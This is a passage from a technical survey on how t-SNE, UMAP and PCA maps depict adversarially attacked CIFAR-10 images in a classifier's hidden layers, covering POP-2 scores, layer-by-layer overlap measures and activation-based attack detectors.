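In the 18,552-point map, a link of weight 0.17 has a target of 0.994, and a link of weight 1 has a target of 0.999. Pairs without a link have a target of 0. The differences in weight between links therefore almost disappear, leaving little more than a record of which points are neighbours.

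Damrich and Hamprecht supported this with several experiments. On gene-activity data from the cells of a small worm, they reversed the weights so that the farthest of the $k$ neighbours had the strongest link, and the map looked similar, if not slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional, starting from the correct positions, and it squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. The published loss for this map was about 70,200, which is worse than the roughly 63,000 it would have been with every point infinitely far from all the others.

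A UMAP plot therefore contains little direct information about how deep an attack has pushed an image into the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack and BIM push images to different depths, but this difference affects the plot mainly by changing which images are on the neighbour lists.

De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as lying on one spectrum, where UMAP has stronger attraction between points and so produces more compact clusters. Keeping t-SNE's exaggeration at about 4 for the whole run gives maps that look much like UMAP's. The white space around a cluster therefore depends partly on the method.

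### Starting positions, neighbour counts and seeds

The t-SNE and UMAP losses both have many local minima, and the one that a run reaches depends on where the points start. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions and found that the quality of the result varied little between runs. But two maps of equal quality can look quite different. For example, both may separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while one places the ships next to the trucks and the other places them on opposite sides. Rotating or mirroring a map does not change its loss, so the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning.

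t-SNE works better when it starts from the PCA plot instead of random positions, with the plot shrunk to a tiny size so that the points can still move freely. This usually preserves more of the broad arrangement of the clusters, and runs no longer differ because of their starting positions. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph to give linked points similar coordinates. According to work that Damrich and Hamprecht cite, this better start accounts for much of the advantage that many users believe UMAP has over t-SNE in arranging clusters faithfully. The random seed still matters for UMAP when the start is fixed, because it also determines which links and random points the algorithm samples. Steinberg and Munro repeated each of their reductions with 100 seeds, which is a good precaution with either method.

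Perplexity has a more predictable effect. A larger value pulls related groups together and shows more of the broad structure, but it blurs fine detail. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and 30 is a common default. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so a perplexity of 30 covers about 3% of a class. One compromise between fine detail and broad structure is to compute the affinities at two perplexities, 30 and about 1% of the number of points, and average them.

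The neighbour count $k$ plays the same part in UMAP. McInnes and colleagues apply UMAP to random points that fill a cube evenly. The data have no clusters, but with a small $k$ the map shows structure that comes only from chance variations in the sample. They regard min-dist as essentially a matter of appearance. A low value packs points densely, and a higher one spreads them out so they do not overlap.

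De Bodt and colleagues recommend varying the perplexity or the neighbour count, since different values bring out different features of the data, and leaving technical settings such as those of the optimiser at their defaults in most cases. t-SNE's learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is one technical setting worth checking. Many implementations long used 200, which is too low for large datasets and can leave a single cluster in several pieces. A rate of $n/12$ works better once that exceeds 200, which for 18,552 points means about 1,550. Some libraries include the factor of 4 from the gradient formula and others drop it, so the same step size can correspond to a rate of $n/48$ in some libraries. Partly because of such differences, de Bodt and colleagues ask authors to report the software version along with the parameters, since reporting only that t-SNE was run with default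 settings may not be enough to reproduce a map a few years later.

### Adding attacked images

Unlike PCA, ordinary t-SNE has no formula that turns new activations into a point. It outputs a list of positions, one for each image in the run, and each position results from the pushes and pulls of all the other points. Ordinary t-SNE therefore cannot add an attacked image to a finished map of clean images.

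The usual solution is to run t-SNE again on the clean and attacked activations together to produce a joint map. The added points change the widths for nearby points and the sum that normalises the $q_{ij}$, and therefore the forces on every clean point. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give an extreme case in which one added point destroyed a map with two clear clusters. Even in less extreme cases, joint maps for FGSM and BIM will place the clean points differently, so a point's position on one is not directly comparable with its position on the other.

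Attacked images also become one another's neighbours. Where clean and attacked images mix evenly, a perplexity of 30 gives each image only about 15 clean neighbours. If an attack moves several hundred automobiles to the same area near the trucks, most of their nearest neighbours may be other attacked automobiles. The joint map could then show them as a separate cluster, even if their activations are close to those of the trucks.

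Out-of-sample placement adds attacked images to a map of clean images without moving the clean ones. A simple version finds the ten clean images whose activations are nearest to those of the attacked image and puts the new point at the median of their map positions. A more elaborate version then adjusts the new point with the t-SNE loss while holding the clean points still. Both versions rely on the clean images including good matches for the attacked one, but whether they do is often what the researcher wants to find out. An attacked image unlike any clean image will still have ten nearest clean neighbours, and the simple version will place it among them, where it will look ordinary.

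A joint map can also start from such a placement. The clean points begin at their positions on the clean map, and the attacked points begin near their clean neighbours. t-SNE then runs on all the points. The clean points can still move, but maps of different attacks that start this way tend to have similar layouts, which makes them easier to compare.

Parametric UMAP trains a neural network, $f_\theta$, to map an image's activations to two coordinates. It starts from the same neighbour graph as ordinary UMAP. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of links, with stronger links more likely to appear, and computes the loss for pulling their ends together. It then shuffles the ends within the batch to make random pairs and adds the loss for pushing those apart. To reduce the total loss, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, whereas ordinary UMAP moves the points directly. Damrich and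 Hamprecht derived the effective loss for this version too. The repulsion formula differs, but if all points have about the same total link weight, it again gives roughly $m \log_2 k / n$, or 0.001 in the example above.

After training, $f_\theta(h)$ gives a position for any activations $h$, including those of attacked images not used in training. Adding these images doesn't move the clean points. Van der Maaten and Hinton planned a similar network for t-SNE in 2008, and van der Maaten published one the following year.

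However, a network trained only on clean activations probably places an attacked image reasonably if the image's activations resemble those of clean images in some class. If they lie far from all the clean activations, the network still outputs two coordinates, but its training never penalised it for misplacing such images.

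## Attacked images on a map of the last hidden layer

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP produce different plots of attacked images, and it is not obvious which to trust. Steinberg and Munro compared them on the same activations, using a score that measures how often an attacked image's position matches the class the network predicted for it. The score varied widely between methods and between attacks. The one attack that fooled the network every time scored lowest with every method.

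### The experiment

Steinberg and Munro took all the activations from a single ResNet-18-style network, using the 9,276 test images it classified correctly. FGSM succeeded on 82.8% of these images, BIM on 99.5% and CW on all of them. For each attack, they had one table of penultimate-layer activations for the clean images and another for the attacked images, each with 9,276 rows and 512 columns.

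To reduce the tables to two columns, they made joint maps with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and parametric UMAP. They also tried out-of-sample placement with every method except t-SNE, because the version in scikit-learn, the library they used, cannot place new points. Another library, openTSNE, can fit new points one at a time against a fixed map, according to *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026).

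Steinberg and Munro ran each of the seven combinations of method and placement with 100 random seeds, using the libraries' default settings.

### The POP-2 score

POP stands for "preserving output predictions", and the 2 is the number of dimensions. For each attacked point, the algorithm finds the nearest clean point on the plot and checks whether that point's class is the one the network predicted for the attacked image. The score is the share of attacked points that pass:

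$$\text{POP-2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c(z_i^{adv}) = \hat y_i\,\big]$$

Here $z_i^{adv}$ is the position of attacked image $i$, $c(z)$ is the class of the clean point nearest to $z$, and $\hat y_i$ is the network's prediction. The bracket counts 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. With five attacked images, the calculation might look like this:

| Attacked image | Network's prediction | Nearest clean point | Match |
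|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Ship | Ship | Yes |
| Automobile | Truck | Truck | Yes |
| Bird | Frog | Deer | No |
| Cat | Dog | Cat | No |
| Horse | Horse | Horse | Yes |

Three of the five match, so POP-2 is 0.6. The attack success rate is 0.8, because the network still recognised the horse. The horse counts as a match, so it raises POP-2 despite the failed attack. The cat lowers POP-2 because its point stayed among the cats even though the network no longer classified it as one. One can think of POP-2 as the accuracy of a reader who finds the clean point nearest to each attacked point and guesses that the network predicted that clean point's class.

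This test makes sense only if an image's neighbours in the penultimate layer usually belong to the class the network predicts. They do for ordinary images: *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) cites several studies in which a vote among the nearest training images in this layer agreed closely with the network's output. Attacked images may be different, because an attack only has to change which class score is highest, and it can do that without moving the image's activations in among those of the new class.

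The clean points on the plot include each attacked image's own clean version, which always has the true class. If an attack barely moves the activations, this will often be the nearest clean point. Such an attack can therefore succeed and still score near 0, well below the 0.1 or so that random guessing among ten classes would give.

POP-2 also ignores the distance to the nearest clean point. Attacked images could form a separate clump in an empty part of the plot and still score 1, as long as the closest clean points had the right class. POP-2 uses only one neighbour, so a point whose nearest neighbour is a ship and whose next nine are airplanes counts the same as a point in the middle of the ships. Steinberg and Munro considered using the nearest class centre instead, but decided against it because a class can form several clusters on a plot, or a cluster that is far from round, and because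 clusters differ in size.

### Scores by method and attack

The averages over 100 seeds were as follows:

| Method | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, joint | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
| Parametric UMAP, joint | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| t-SNE, joint | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP, out-of-sample | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA, joint | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA, out-of-sample | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
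| UMAP, out-of-sample | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

UMAP and t-SNE both score almost perfectly on BIM images, and their unrounded averages differ by 0.0002, or about two images. PCA scores only 0.406 on the same activations, almost certainly because its projection loses most of the class grouping. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP used the class labels, so they could hardly have put 99.5% of the attacked images next to the right one of ten classes unless the activations already grouped them that way.

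FGSM scores lower than BIM with every method except out-of-sample UMAP. Steinberg and Munro found this interesting because BIM is FGSM repeated in small steps. A likely reason is that BIM keeps raising the loss after the class has changed, while FGSM's single step leaves more images near a border. The FGSM score probably also includes the images on which the attack failed, since the algorithm has no step that removes them. If all the failed attacks counted as matches, the successful FGSM attacks alone would score about 0.83 on the joint UMAP map.

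The scores hardly changed from seed to seed. The standard deviation was 0.0004 for joint UMAP on BIM, and at most about 0.01 for any of the joint maps. But the seeds affected only the two-dimensional reduction, and all the maps came from one trained network. Retraining the network could change the scores more. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained a new target network of the same design and attacked it with the same FGSM settings. The success rate was 78.9% instead of 82.8%. POP-2 could easily shift by a similar amount, so small differences in the table don't justify ranking the methods, especially as nobody had tuned them.

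### Why a perfect attack scores low

CW fooled the network on all 9,276 images, but on the joint UMAP map about 6,060 of them had a nearest clean neighbour from a class other than the one the network predicted. A reader guessing the network's predictions by nearest neighbour would be wrong almost two times in three on this map, and almost four times in five with t-SNE. When Steinberg and Munro plotted the attacked airplanes with out-of-sample parametric UMAP, many of the CW points sat just outside the airplane cluster. Anyone who saw that plot without the success rate would probably conclude that the attack had mostly failed.

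Steinberg and Munro did not determine the cause. They suggested looking for a score or a reduction method better suited to CW. A likely cause is that CW is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, but their experiment did not test this.

The function $f$ in the CW objective has a setting for how decisively the attack should win. Carlini and Wagner define it for targeted attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and the untargeted counterpart is

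$$f(x') = \max\Big(s_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} s_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the score for class $i$, $y$ is the true class and $\kappa$ is the confidence. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches its minimum as soon as a wrong class draws level with the true one. Going any further makes the change to the image longer and gains nothing. With $\kappa = 100$, the attack has a reason to keep going until the wrong class leads by 100.

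Steinberg and Munro almost certainly used $\kappa = 0$. They report running CW with default parameters, and the documentation for their attack library, CleverHans' *attacks module*, lists a default confidence of 0 alongside the same learning rate, search steps and iteration limit that they give. Their follow-up also describes 0 as the default. According to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), this setting generally yields images close to the decision boundary, and higher confidence yields images farther away. In theory, according to *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), a successful attack converges to a solution on the boundary.

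Rounding undid the attack, which fits this explanation. Rounding shifts each pixel value by at most half an intensity level, so the CW images must have been extremely close to their clean versions. The clean version lies on the other side of the boundary, so the attacked image is at least as close to the boundary as to the clean image.

In a network with complete neural collapse, an image on the border between two classes is equally far from both class means in the penultimate layer. In a real network, images scatter around the means, so the clean point nearest to a border image could easily come from either class, and it could be the image's own clean version. CW could therefore well score low even on a map that shows every point's neighbours correctly.

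Checking whether the map placed the attacked images correctly requires the same score in all 512 dimensions, which Steinberg and Munro do not report. Their definition already covers any number of dimensions, and comparing each attacked image with each clean one, about 86 million pairs, takes a modern graphics card seconds. A 512-dimensional score for CW of around 0.3 would mean that the map gives a fair picture of where the attack leaves its images, while a score of 0.9 would mean that it puts most of them in the wrong place. Without that score, a low POP-2 score cannot be attributed to the projection. The missing score matters less for BIM, because the near-perfect maps show that the hidden layer contains the information needed. For CW, all seven versions score low, so comparing them with one another does not show whether the projection is responsible.

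The three joint neighbour embeddings disagree about CW. UMAP scores 0.347 and t-SNE 0.214, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds, so at least one must depart from the true neighbours. In a set of news articles, Bergam and colleagues observed that UMAP tends to place outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE tends to leave them at the edges. Something similar could be happening here, but that would not show which map is closer to the activations.

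The closest thing to the missing control is a study of another network. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.2% accuracy and a last hidden layer of 256 units. For images whose predicted class an attack had changed from one particular class to another, they used the full activations to find the nearest training images from those two classes. CW images often had more neighbours from the correct class than from the predicted one, even near the last hidden layer, whereas almost all the neighbours of PGD images came from the predicted class. The CW changes were also much smaller, with an average $L_2$ length of 0.21 compared with 1.46 for PGD.

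This supports the boundary explanation and makes it less likely that the low CW scores are purely an artefact of the projection. It does not provide the missing number, because Pócoš and colleagues used a different network architecture, looked at a few selected pairs of classes, and left the other eight classes out of each count.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) found a similar contrast with a classifier that uses an image's nearest training images in every layer. Against CW with $\kappa = 0$, this classifier recovered the true class for 94.4% of handwritten digits, 80.5% of house numbers and 74.5% of traffic signs. Against BIM, it recovered between 13.6% and 17.9%. These figures are weaker evidence about the last hidden layer because they also depend on the early layers, where attacked images tend to keep their original neighbours.

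A direct test would be to raise $\kappa$ and see whether POP-2 rises with it. Steinberg and Munro already made suitable images in the follow-up, where they ran CW with a confidence of 100 so that the attack would transfer to other networks, and then rounded the results. The attacked network still classified only 0.07% of these images correctly. Across 1,024 separately trained networks, average accuracy on the same images was 5.9%, compared with 41.1% for BIM and 61.7% for FGSM. Raising the confidence therefore made CW, which rounding could previously undo, the attack that transferred best. The follow-up was about detecting attacks and contains no POP-2 scores, but if the boundary explanation is right, these images should score far higher than 0.347.

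### What the maps showed

Steinberg and Munro published two sets of maps, both showing attacked images as black points over a faded background of clean ones. The first set uses UMAP and shows FGSM attacks on airplanes, automobiles and birds. The second uses out-of-sample parametric UMAP and shows airplanes under each of the three attacks.

The clean images formed one cluster per class, with vehicles on one side, animals on the other, and airplanes and birds joining the two halves. The separate clusters reflect which images are neighbours, which these methods are designed to preserve, but the division into two sides depends on distances between clusters, which they preserve much less reliably. The division is plausible, and Steinberg and Munro saw it in other plots too. But under complete neural collapse all class means are equally far apart, so there would be no vehicle side. If the grouping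 is real, it comes from departures from complete collapse, such as airplane images whose activations lie partway towards the birds. The distances between the class means in the full activations would show how large those departures are.

Many of the attacked automobiles landed in the truck cluster and seemed to fill it evenly. The FGSM score of 0.862 gives good reason to believe that they are also neighbours of trucks in the activations. The even spread is less certain because it depends on distances and densities within the cluster. Both t-SNE and UMAP adjust to the local density around each point, so attacked automobiles packed into one small region of the activations could still look evenly spread on the map.

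Attacked birds spread most widely over the map. This could mean that they reached more clusters than the other classes did, which is a claim about neighbours and could be checked without a map by counting the network's predictions for attacked birds. It could also mean that they covered more area, which is a claim about distances. Many of the attacked airplanes were between the airplane and bird clusters, which suggests that their neighbours came from both classes. It is harder to judge from the map how close they came to either cluster.

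In the second set, FGSM moved airplanes to the left edge of the ship cluster and BIM moved them to the right. The same trained function placed every point, and it always gives identical activations the same position, so points in different places must have different activations. The two groups of attacked airplanes therefore differ in the penultimate layer, but the distance between them on the plot is not a reliable measure of how much they differ.

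The CW airplanes just outside their own cluster need more cautious interpretation, because the gap could be narrower or wider in the activations than on the map. Some of these points also occupied an area above the airplane cluster with few clean images, which did not happen with FGSM or BIM. The attack may have produced activations unlike those of any clean class, or the function may have had too few clean examples to learn what belongs there.

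### Joint maps or out-of-sample placement

Steinberg and Munro preferred out-of-sample placement for comparing attacks because the clean points stay where they are, but it usually lowered the score. For parametric UMAP, the only neighbour embedding that worked reasonably well with both joint and out-of-sample placement, the out-of-sample score was lower by about 0.04 on FGSM, 0.01 on BIM and 0.07 on CW. A higher score does not always mean a more accurate map. If the CW score in all 512 dimensions were 0.26, the out-of-sample map, which scores about 0.27, would be more accurate than the joint map, which scores 0.34.

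With PCA, it made less difference whether the attacked images were used to fit the plane. Including them raised the score for BIM from 0.377 to 0.406 and slightly lowered it for CW, whose images probably moved less.

Out-of-sample UMAP failed on BIM, scoring 0.138, while out-of-sample parametric UMAP, also fitted only to clean images, scored 0.977. UMAP's score would have been close to 0 if it had left the attacked images among their original classes, so their positions seem to have had little relation to either their old class or their new one. Whole groups of points probably landed together beside the wrong cluster. The standard deviation between seeds was more than ten times the 0.003 or so expected if each point had landed independently at random.

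This looks more like a fault in the procedure for placing new points on the map than a property of the attack. *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction for Large Data via Out-of-Sample Extensions* (2024) tests such procedures on data sets of up to 50 million points. It reports finding no explicit published description of UMAP's procedure, only similar mechanics in the source code. Parametric UMAP, introduced in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020), needs no such procedure because its trained network places the points.

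Out-of-sample placement has another limitation even when it works. In the scheme that *Out-of-Core Dimensionality Reduction* describes, new points do not influence one another, so attacked images cannot draw together into a group of their own. The advantage is that the result does not depend on how many points are added or in what order, which is useful when two attacks succeed on different numbers of images.

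A joint map can show such a group. Pócoš and colleagues made UMAP maps of test images together with attacked images and with noise patterns that the network classified with at least 95% confidence. The noise patterns were well separated from the test images. But joint maps do not always separate unusual images. On a t-SNE map of ResNet-18 activations in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), some photographs of textures appeared inside the CIFAR-10 clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles.

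A fixed clean background is worth a small loss in score when comparing where several attacks send the same airplanes. A joint map is the better starting point for finding out whether attacked images form a group that clean images do not. With out-of-sample placement, holding back some clean images and adding them in the same way as the attacked ones also helps. If the held-back airplanes do not land among the other airplanes, the positions of the attacked ones mean very little. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark* includes a control of this kind, with 50 fresh normal points alongside its artificial anomalies.

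## Following an attack from layer to layer

Maps of the penultimate layer show where an attacked image ends up, but not at which layer it separates from its clean version. The two are almost identical at the input, but by the penultimate layer an attack such as BIM has moved nearly every image among those of another class. To find the layer where they separate, a researcher can record the activations at many layers, compute a map for each, and compare the positions of the clean and attacked points.

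### One t-SNE map per layer

Valentim and colleagues followed attacks from layer to layer in two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. WRN-28-10 is a hand-designed wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers, most of them in three groups of four blocks. Its clean accuracy averaged 94.84%. The other network came from DENSER, a program that evolves network designs through random variation and selection. It has ten convolutional layers, and its clean accuracy averaged 93.68%.

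They split the test set in half at random ten times, keeping the classes balanced, and analysed 5,000 images from each split. They attacked the correctly classified images with APGD, using budgets of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$. For each layer they then ran t-SNE on the clean and attacked activations together, with a perplexity of 50, 1,500 steps and a PCA start. The maps also included the misclassified clean images, which had no attacked versions, so a map for WRN-28-10 had about 9,700 points.

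Comparing this many maps by eye is laborious, so Valentim and colleagues defined an overlap measure. If clean image $i$ is at $z_i$ on the map and its attacked version is at $z_i^{adv}$, the pair overlaps when

$$\|z_i - z_i^{adv}\| < \min_{j:\, y_j \neq y_i} \|z_i - z_j\|$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean image to the nearest clean image of another class. Suppose an attack moves an airplane two units across the map. The pair overlaps if the nearest clean image of another class is a bird three units from the airplane's original position, but not if the bird is one unit away. The layer's value is the share of pairs that overlap, from 0 to 1.

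Unlike POP-2, this measure doesn't use the network's prediction. It can show that an attacked image has moved away from its clean version, but not which class it has moved towards.

### Where the overlap disappears

In both networks the measure was close to 1 in the first layers and close to 0 by the end. These are the results for APGD with cross-entropy loss:

| Network | Budget | Where the measure falls | Where it is near 0 |
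|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.5 in $L_2$ | Last group of blocks | After the second block of that group |
| WRN-28-10 | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ | By the start of the last group | After the first block of that group |
| DENSER | 0.5 in $L_2$ | Mostly at the last convolution | At the activation layer after it |
| DENSER | 8/255 in $L_\infty$ | At the fourth convolution, then again later | From the last convolution on |

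The overlap disappears earlier under the looser 8/255 budget, as expected. Two other versions of APGD gave similar trends, except that DENSER's values stayed high until later in the network. An earlier study of undefended networks found the same general pattern without plots, using a similarity score that was high in early layers and near zero in the last one.

DENSER had an odd result at 8/255. The measure dropped sharply at the fourth convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then fell again to 0.

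Valentim and colleagues also inspected the maps visually. Under the $L_2$ attack, few attacked points had separated from their clean versions just before DENSER's last convolution, but many had just after it, and these seemed to encircle the clean points. On the map of the class scores, the clean images clustered by true class, while the attacked images formed clusters of mixed true classes. This would be expected if the attacked images had clustered by predicted class, but confirming that would require colouring the map by prediction.

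They conclude that the differences emerge "early on", in the layers that extract features. This is true in that the separation begins before the final classification step. But the lasting fall comes fairly late in both networks, and under the $L_2$ attack on DENSER most of it comes at the last convolution.

They also compare how much of each network the $L_2$ attack affects. In WRN-28-10, the measure drops below 0.4 at the 23rd of 28 convolutional layers and stays below it for the rest, so six layers, or 21%, are affected. In DENSER, it falls below 0.4 only at the last of ten convolutional layers. The attacks reduced the accuracy of both networks to nearly zero, so this difference does not make DENSER safer.

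### Testing the measure

Each t-SNE map has its own scale, so a move of five units in one layer cannot be compared with a move of ten in another. The overlap measure partly avoids this problem because it compares two distances on the same map, so doubling every distance leaves the result unchanged.

However, the threshold changes from layer to layer. In early layers the classes mix, so the nearest image of another class is usually very close, and an attacked point must land almost on top of its clean version to count as overlapping. In late layers the classes form separate clusters, so a point can often move some way within its cluster and still pass. The share of pairs that pass falls with depth even though the test gets easier.

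The difference is large. If an attacked point's position were as random as any clean point's and unrelated to its clean version, its chance of passing would be about 0.0002 where the classes mix completely, because it would have to land closer to its clean version than about 4,270 clean images from other classes. With ten well-separated clusters, the chance could be as high as 0.1, because any point that landed in the right cluster might pass. The threshold alone would thus make the measure rise with depth, so it can't explain a fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. I see no reason to doubt that attacked images leave their clean neighbours in the later layers.

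A sharp fall in overlap between two layers is good evidence that the neighbours changed there, but weak evidence of an equally sharp jump in the activations. t-SNE pulls an image and its attacked version together strongly while the attacked version is by far the image's nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 50, the pull is much weaker once the attacked version is no closer than dozens of other images, and the map may then place it almost anywhere among them or in another cluster. A modest change in the activations can therefore separate an overlapping pair. Bergam and colleagues show that in some data sets, tiny changes are enough to rearrange the whole map.

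The varying threshold could also explain DENSER's dip and recovery. At the fourth convolution, images of other classes may be so close on the map that even a small displacement breaks the overlap. If the classes then start to separate, the same displacement no longer breaks the overlap a few layers later. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the network recovers, which is also possible, since later layers can discard part of a perturbation. Reporting the two distances separately, in the full activations, would help to distinguish these explanations.

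The experiment also lacks a control with random noise of the same size as the attack. If noisy copies separated from their originals at the same layers, the separation would reflect a general sensitivity to change. The ten splits add little certainty, because any two random halves of the test set share about half their images and every split uses the same two trained networks.

Valentim and colleagues raise this last problem. They tried retraining the networks but could not reproduce the results of the pre-trained WRN-28-10, and they suggest that how a network is trained may affect its robustness. The layers at which the overlap disappears may therefore be specific to one set of weights, and the comparison between a hand-designed network and an evolved one rests on a single example of each.

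They proposed using the measure to guide the evolution of more robust networks. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes the system they later built, which instead scored candidates on clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. The best design reached 47% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, and about 40% under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

### Lining up maps of different layers

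Readers cannot reliably follow a cluster from layer to layer across separately computed t-SNE maps, because clusters can change places from one map to the next. Rauber and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting the finished maps cannot undo this.

They also tried starting each layer's map from the previous layer's finished map. This worked poorly because each run began from a better position than the last, so some of the change between maps came from t-SNE's continued optimization. They instead computed one map of the first layer from a random start and used it as the starting point for every layer. They then joined each image's successive positions into a trail. For 2,000 handwritten digits in a network with four hidden layers, only a few trails crossed from one cluster to another.

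The PCA initialization that Valentim and colleagues used does not align the maps in this way, because PCA is computed separately for each layer and the leading directions of one layer need not correspond to those of the next. Their overlap measure does not depend on where a cluster sits, but a visual comparison between layers does.

Another option is to compute two maps at once and penalise differences between them. *Visualizing How Embeddings Generalize* (2019) calls this "yoked" t-SNE and builds on an earlier method by Rauber and colleagues. If the two maps have losses $C_1$ and $C_2$, the total is roughly

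$$C = C_1 + C_2 + \lambda \sum_i \|z_i^{(1)} - z_i^{(2)}\|$$

where $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$ are the positions of image $i$ on the two maps. With a small $\lambda$, each map remains close to an ordinary t-SNE map, but points stay in similar places where possible. For studying attacks, it would make sense to apply the penalty only to the clean images. Otherwise it would also hold back the attacked points, whose movement is what the researcher wants to see.

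Linear projections offer a more exact alignment. As *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* explains, any linear step in a network amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The software can leave out these rotations because they do not change the shape of the data, and the Grand Tour rotates the points anyway. The viewer then sees only the stretching and the effect of the nonlinear steps between layers. With Fashion-MNIST, this alignment made it possible to trace the separation of shoes from other clothing back to the fifth layer. The method gets cumbersome in large networks because their convolutional layers correspond to enormous matrices.

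Cantareira (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, presents a tool that draws a clean image and its attacked version as two lines through the network's layers. The user looks for the layer where the lines diverge sharply and can then inspect that layer's individual units. The distance between the lines may be as unreliable as the distance between points on a map, so the user needs to check the activations to confirm that the images diverge where the lines seem to.

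Clusters in the middle layers of a network also may not correspond to classes. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) plots 12 layers of a CIFAR-10 network and a longer series for Fashion-MNIST. In the Fashion-MNIST series, two kinds of bag form separate groups, but the distinction weakens or disappears towards the output because training does not reward it. An attacked image that changes clusters in a middle layer may therefore still be among images of its own class.

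### Counting label switches

One can also follow an image's neighbours through the network without a map. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, reasoned that an attacked image should resemble its original class in the first layers and another class in the last, so its neighbours must change along the way. They built a detector to look for this change and tested it on a VGG16, an older network design, that had 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

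For each layer, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and labelled an image according to its five nearest clean images. An image passing through the network thus collects a series of labels, such as bird, deer, deer, airplane, airplane. From clean images they estimated $p_i$, the probability that the label changes on reaching layer $i$. The score of a new image is

$$LL = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{switches}} \log p_i \;+ \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{switches}} \log (1 - p_i)$$

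and the detector flags the image if the score is too low. Clean images often switch labels in early layers but rarely in late ones. If half of them switch at some early layer, an image's score changes by $-0.69$ there whether it switches or not. If only 2% switch at a late layer, a switch there costs 3.9 and staying put costs 0.02. The late switches therefore largely decide the outcome.

Katzir and Elovici attacked the network with CW, choosing a random target class for each image, and fooled it every time. The detector's AUC was 0.92, meaning that it rated a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one 92% of the time. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the AUC was 0.95. Clean images that the network misclassified were 6.3% of all clean images but 30% to 40% of the false alarms, so late label switches are evidently a sign of ordinary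 mistakes as well as attacks.

The attacked images also switched classes more often than clean ones through most of the network, so a single move from the true class to the target doesn't fully describe their path.

The paper includes t-SNE plots of every fourth layer, coloured by true class, in which mixed colours gradually separate into distinct areas. These plots illustrate the detector's assumption, but the detector works with up to 100 dimensions per layer and does not use the plots. Its AUC therefore supports the idea that neighbours change between layers, but is not evidence that t-SNE shows those changes accurately.

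The choice of attack may have made detection easier. Katzir and Elovici ran CW on CIFAR-10 with a confidence of 5. With a confidence of 0, an image might keep most of its original neighbours even in the last layers, leaving fewer switches to detect. They used 0 on handwritten digits and still got an AUC of 0.91, so the method does not depend entirely on the higher setting. They did not test an attack designed to fool both the network and the detector. They relied on nearest-neighbour labels providing no gradient for an attacker to follow, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee safety.

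### How much the change grows at each step

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the effect of an attack directly in the activations. For a layer with $D_k$ activations, $z_k$, they computed the average squared change and its growth at the next layer:

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x^{adv}) - z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

The researchers took the same measurements for harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) and set an upper bound for each step at three standard deviations above the harmless average. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 97.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. Three other CIFAR-10 networks gave similar results, with 90% to 97% of attacked images exceeding the bound.

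This comparison provides a control that the overlap measure lacks, although some of the harmless changes are better controls than others. Random noise is a fairer match for an attack than a flip is, because a flip changes almost every pixel, so the difference starts large and has less room to grow.

In all four CIFAR-10 networks, the largest growth most often came at the final step, from the last hidden layer to the class scores. This seems to conflict with the t-SNE results, which showed nearly complete separation before that step. The division by $D_k$ may be part of the explanation. A ResNet-18 goes from 512 activations to ten class scores, so the average squared change would grow by a factor of 51 even if the total stayed the same. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the factor is only about 5, and the largest growth in the ResNet-18 most often came on entering the last group of blocks,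 roughly where the overlap disappeared in WRN-28-10. The division does not distort the comparison with harmless changes, because the same factor applies to both.

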